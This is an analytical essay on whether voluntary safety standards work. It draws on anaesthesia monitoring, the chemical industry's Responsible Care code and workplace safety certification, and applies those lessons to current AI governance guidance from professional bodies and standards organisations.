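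Harvard's teaching hospitals insured themselves against malpractice claims, and their insurer asked whether doctors could have prevented the worst accidents. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) recount in *From the Literature* that these questions prompted a committee of anaesthetists to write monitoring standards. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which published the standards, describes them as specific, detailed and mandatory for all nine hospitals. The committee expected resistance from colleagues but met none, having kept to precautions that every hospital could afford.

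In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for the whole profession. They required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the operation, continually check the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation, keep a heart trace running, and record heart rate and blood pressure every five minutes. No law required this, but almost every American anaesthetist complied, and the standards became the standard of care.

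In *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, Eichhorn (1989) examined the cases reported to a liability insurer from the nine hospitals between 1976 and 1988. According to Islam and Auerbach's summary, he found 11 major accidents that anaesthesia alone had caused, among more than a million operations. Eight were preventable, because staff had failed to ventilate the patient or to supply enough oxygen. Only one accident happened after Harvard adopted its standards in mid-1985. If the standards had made no difference, two or three would probably have happened in that period, so the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

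National death rates from anaesthesia fell much further, but estimates of the decline vary. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (1999) cites a mid-century estimate of about one death per 2,000 anaesthetics. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* reports an improvement from one in 2,500 to one in 13,000 over fifty years. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* gave a rate of about one in 200,000. Much of the difference probably depends on which deaths researchers attribute to the anaesthetic.

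Part of the fall in anaesthetic deaths came before the standards. Islam and Auerbach cite an estimate of about 5,000 deaths a year in the United States in the 1970s, and an assessment published in 1985 that put the figure at roughly half that. Drugs and training were also improving, and manufacturers brought out reliable pulse oximeters, clips that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* also lists a 1982 television documentary that alarmed the public about deaths under anaesthesia, and the founding of the safety foundation.

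Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter. Staff using oximeters noticed more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients died in hospital or had complications as often as those in the other group. This is evidence against any large benefit to ordinary patients. It provides little evidence about rare disasters, because at Harvard's rate of eight preventable accidents per million operations, a trial of that size would most likely have included none.

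Harvard's committee also hoped to slow the rise in malpractice costs. Anaesthetists' premiums fell in later years, but they would probably have eased anyway after the mid-1980s crisis in American liability insurance.

The monitoring standards probably saved some lives, though nobody can say how many. They required someone to watch for the failures that had killed patients, and practice varied so much at the time that many hospitals must have been doing less than the standards required. There is no sign that anaesthetists who already did more than the minimum cut back, perhaps because they had little to gain from doing so.

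### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies.

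King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes prescribed activities and left the results to each firm. Members had to achieve an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the association did not specify how much. A company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study it had expelled no members for poor performance.

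King and Lenox had unusually good data because federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. Their study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Large firms, well-known firms, and firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members reduced their emissions no faster than other firms. In the simpler of the researchers' models, members reduced them more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each firm with itself over time. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a visitor to a member's plant could have seen real progress and credited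 it to the code.

King and Lenox partly attribute the result to a "smoke screen". Once every member has the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad, and after an accident a firm can point to its membership as evidence that it was not negligent. A bad firm therefore has more to gain from joining than a good one. They caution that members might have reported emissions more honestly than other firms, and that their models accounted for only a small part of the variation between firms.

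Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. If dirty firms join because cutting their pollution is unusually difficult, simply comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. The researchers therefore looked for factors that would push a company to join but would not directly affect pollution at a given plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company under political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure might persuade the company to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana, where nobody has pressed it to clean up.

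Using this method on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction from membership, and several versions of its model showed pollution rising by 7 to 9 per cent relative to plant size.

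The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year.

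A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and injures its workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Members already wanted to prevent explosions, and the advice helped them do it. Following the advice on pollution meant spending money to benefit other people, and nobody punished members who didn't.

### What outside certification added

Since 2005 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has required independent auditors to certify each member. Members had to finish their first audit by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. King and Lenox had recommended such outside checks, so the change was a fair test of their diagnosis.

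*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no statistically detectable effect of certification on plants' emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no detectable effect on accidents among 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks, which it could have without reducing its emissions.

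Another reason, the researchers' drafts suggest, is that the law already required most of what the code recommended by the time the auditors arrived. Government rules covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found that the programme no longer reduced accidents after 1995. Either the early members had made the easy improvements or other firms had caught up.

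Membership also did not make the firms very open with outsiders. Members had promised to make information about their policies public. Li and colleagues report that campaigners tested this in 1992 by telephoning 192 plants in the programme with nine questions. Fifty-eight per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the association introduced reviews by other members, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

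### Do firms with a safety certificate have fewer injuries?

The older standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, for managing health and safety at work, which ISO 45001 has replaced. Auditors for both health and safety standards check whether a company identifies hazards, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems, but they do not require a particular injury rate.

Certified firms often look safer, but well-run firms are more likely to buy a certificate and would have had fewer accidents even without one. Accredia and INAIL's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) reports accident rates 22.6 per cent lower at certified Italian companies. Accredia accredits Italy's certifiers, so it also has an interest in a favourable result.

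*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used Danish insurance records to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones that had no certificate. The certified workplaces' risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was almost the same, 15 per cent lower, three years after. Certified workplaces were therefore safer to begin with, and certification did not make them any safer, unless some firms improved while preparing for the audit more than two years ahead of it.

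An American study, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), reached a more favourable result. It also found that safer workplaces chose to certify. It then matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one, compared how their injuries changed, and found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent. The American figures come from employers' own injury records, while the Danish ones come from insurance cases, and a firm that wants to keep its certificate has some reason to record fewer minor injuries. That might account for part of the gap, though nobody has shown that it does.

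Elsewhere the picture is no clearer:

- In Spain, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, studied 5,147 firms. Certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents but more deaths per employee, and only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. Firms in dangerous industries were more likely to certify, so this is the selection problem in reverse.
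- In Korea, Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had better internal arrangements for safety but no significant difference in injuries or deaths.

A focus on paperwork may explain some of the disappointing results. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found a small group of certified firms with plenty of safety procedures but few specific measures to prevent accidents, a pattern that could be "window dressing". Hohnen and Hasle, in *Making work environment auditable*, argue that certification also changes which problems a firm works on, even when the firm complies fully. An auditor can check whether every ladder has an inspection label much more easily than whether staff are exhausted.

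None of these studies found that certified firms became more dangerous after the audit. In Denmark, where researchers followed the same workplaces for years, certified firms' safety advantage hardly changed. This offers some reassurance that careful firms don't relax once certified, but it also suggests that careless firms seldom get certified because they don't apply.

### What the successful programmes had in common

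In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says effective programmes have a way to discipline members, an impartial evaluator and a forum where members can revise the rules. He says his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but later studies of the programme's outside audits hardly support that. His list is still a good start, and the older cases help refine it.

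First, a requirement has to be specific enough that an outsider can see whether it was met, and it has to bear directly on the failure that causes harm. It need not set a limit on the harm itself. The anaesthetists' standards set no maximum death rate but called for a blood pressure reading every five minutes, which anyone can check on the patient's chart and which can reveal bleeding. A requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste meets neither condition.

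Outside checks help only if the checker looks at the right thing and somebody acts on the findings. Evidence on government safety inspections is useful here, partly because some of it comes from better experiments than the studies of voluntary codes. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) compared more than 400 Californian firms that the state had picked at random for inspection with similar firms that it had not, and found that inspections reduced injuries with no detectable job loss. Penalties seem to matter a great deal. An earlier review, as summarised in *Systematic literature review on the effects of occupational safety and health*, found strong evidence that inspections with penalties work and some evidence that those without penalties have no effect.

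Penalties can come from outside the association. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry was also much smaller than the chemical industry and had less competition, so its operators had less to gain from skimping on safety. Another reason to leave penalties to an outside body is that antitrust law makes it risky for an ordinary trade association to punish its members.

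Somebody also has to collect data on incidents, or neither the drafters nor their critics can tell whether the guidance works. Eichhorn could count accidents because one insurer received the reports from nine hospitals, and King and Lenox could measure pollution because a federal law required it to be reported. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

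Lastly, the drafters have to keep revising their guidance. The American anaesthetists had amended their standards by 1998, while the chemical association left its codes largely unchanged until the law had overtaken most of them.

### How the AI documents compare

Published figures on AI guidance measure adoption rather than harm. The 2023 hospital survey, for example, counted hospitals that had tested their models but did not count patients harmed by them. *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence have a measurable impact on worker injury or illness?* systematically reviews AI tools meant to prevent accidents, not guidance on using AI well. Part of the reason is that the guidance is new. King and Lenox had three years of data from before Responsible Care and seven from after it began, whereas by early December 2026 the surveyors' standard had been in force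 for nine months and the Joint Commission had offered its certificate for six.

It is possible, though, to check the documents against what worked elsewhere.

| Text | Who decides how many errors are acceptable? | Who checks from outside? | What can a careless user lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyors' AI standard (RICS) | The firm | RICS, if it investigates | The title of chartered surveyor |
| Newfoundland engineers' guideline (PEGNL) | The engineer | The regulator, if someone complains | The right to practise |
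| Hospital AI certificate (Joint Commission) | The hospital | A Joint Commission reviewer | The certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | A certification body | The certificate |
| COSO's guidance on generative AI | The company | An auditor who chooses to refer to it | Possibly a clean opinion on its controls |
| Bank framework (Cyber Risk Institute) | The bank | Nobody has to | Nothing directly |

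Every text in the table leaves the acceptable error rate to the user. Guidance may still make practice safer without setting a rate, since the anaesthetists did not set one either, but they prescribed the check and its frequency. Most of the AI texts instead prescribe a process for choosing checks. A bank that tests its chatbot with 300 questions every week and one that tests it with 20 questions a year can both meet an objective about monitoring accuracy, just as two chemical firms could both meet a promise to reduce waste.

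A few requirements are easy to check, like a blood pressure reading. A disciplinary committee can see from the file whether an engineer in Newfoundland ran the guideline's minimum tests. The surveyors' quarterly review of the risk register is just as easy to verify, but it is much less directly connected to the mistake that would hurt a client. AIUC-1's quarterly tests come closest to blood pressure readings in frequency, though the company that runs them also sells the insurance.

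Professional bodies are much better placed than industry associations to impose penalties, and the nuclear and inspection evidence suggests that this ability matters more than certification. In AI, however, the threat of penalties remains theoretical until a body imposes one.

The largest gap is the lack of shared data on failures. Hospitals and surveying firms do not have to publish what they find, and insurers have collected little data of their own. The main exception is the radiologists' Assess-AI registry.

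The chemical industry's experience also suggests that AI guidance is likely to help, even without penalties, when a company's mistakes mainly hurt the company itself. If a company's reconciliation tool posts wrong entries, its own accounts are wrong, so its managers have good reason to follow COSO's advice on locking the tool's limits. But a lender whose model refuses too many creditworthy applicants from one group loses only a little business, and most of the harm falls on the applicants, so voluntary guidance is less likely to reduce unfair refusals than accounting errors.

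For now, the effect of guidance on the worst practice probably matters more than its effect on the best. In the hospital survey, 39 per cent of the hospitals with predictive models had not tested the models' accuracy on local data. Those hospitals are not necessarily careless in other ways, and the break-even share of one third comes from invented figures. But where so many users have not yet done the basic checks, guidance could improve the worst of them a great deal, and only a minority of firms can have habits much better than the guidance recommends.

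That balance will shift as the basic checks become routine, so revision matters more for AI than it did for older technologies. The anaesthetists could leave a five-minute rule alone for years because patients' bodies do not change. A supplier can replace the model behind a hospital's sepsis alarm or a bank's chatbot overnight, and a check designed for the old model may miss the new one's mistakes. COSO went 21 years between editions of its internal control framework, which would be far too long for AI.
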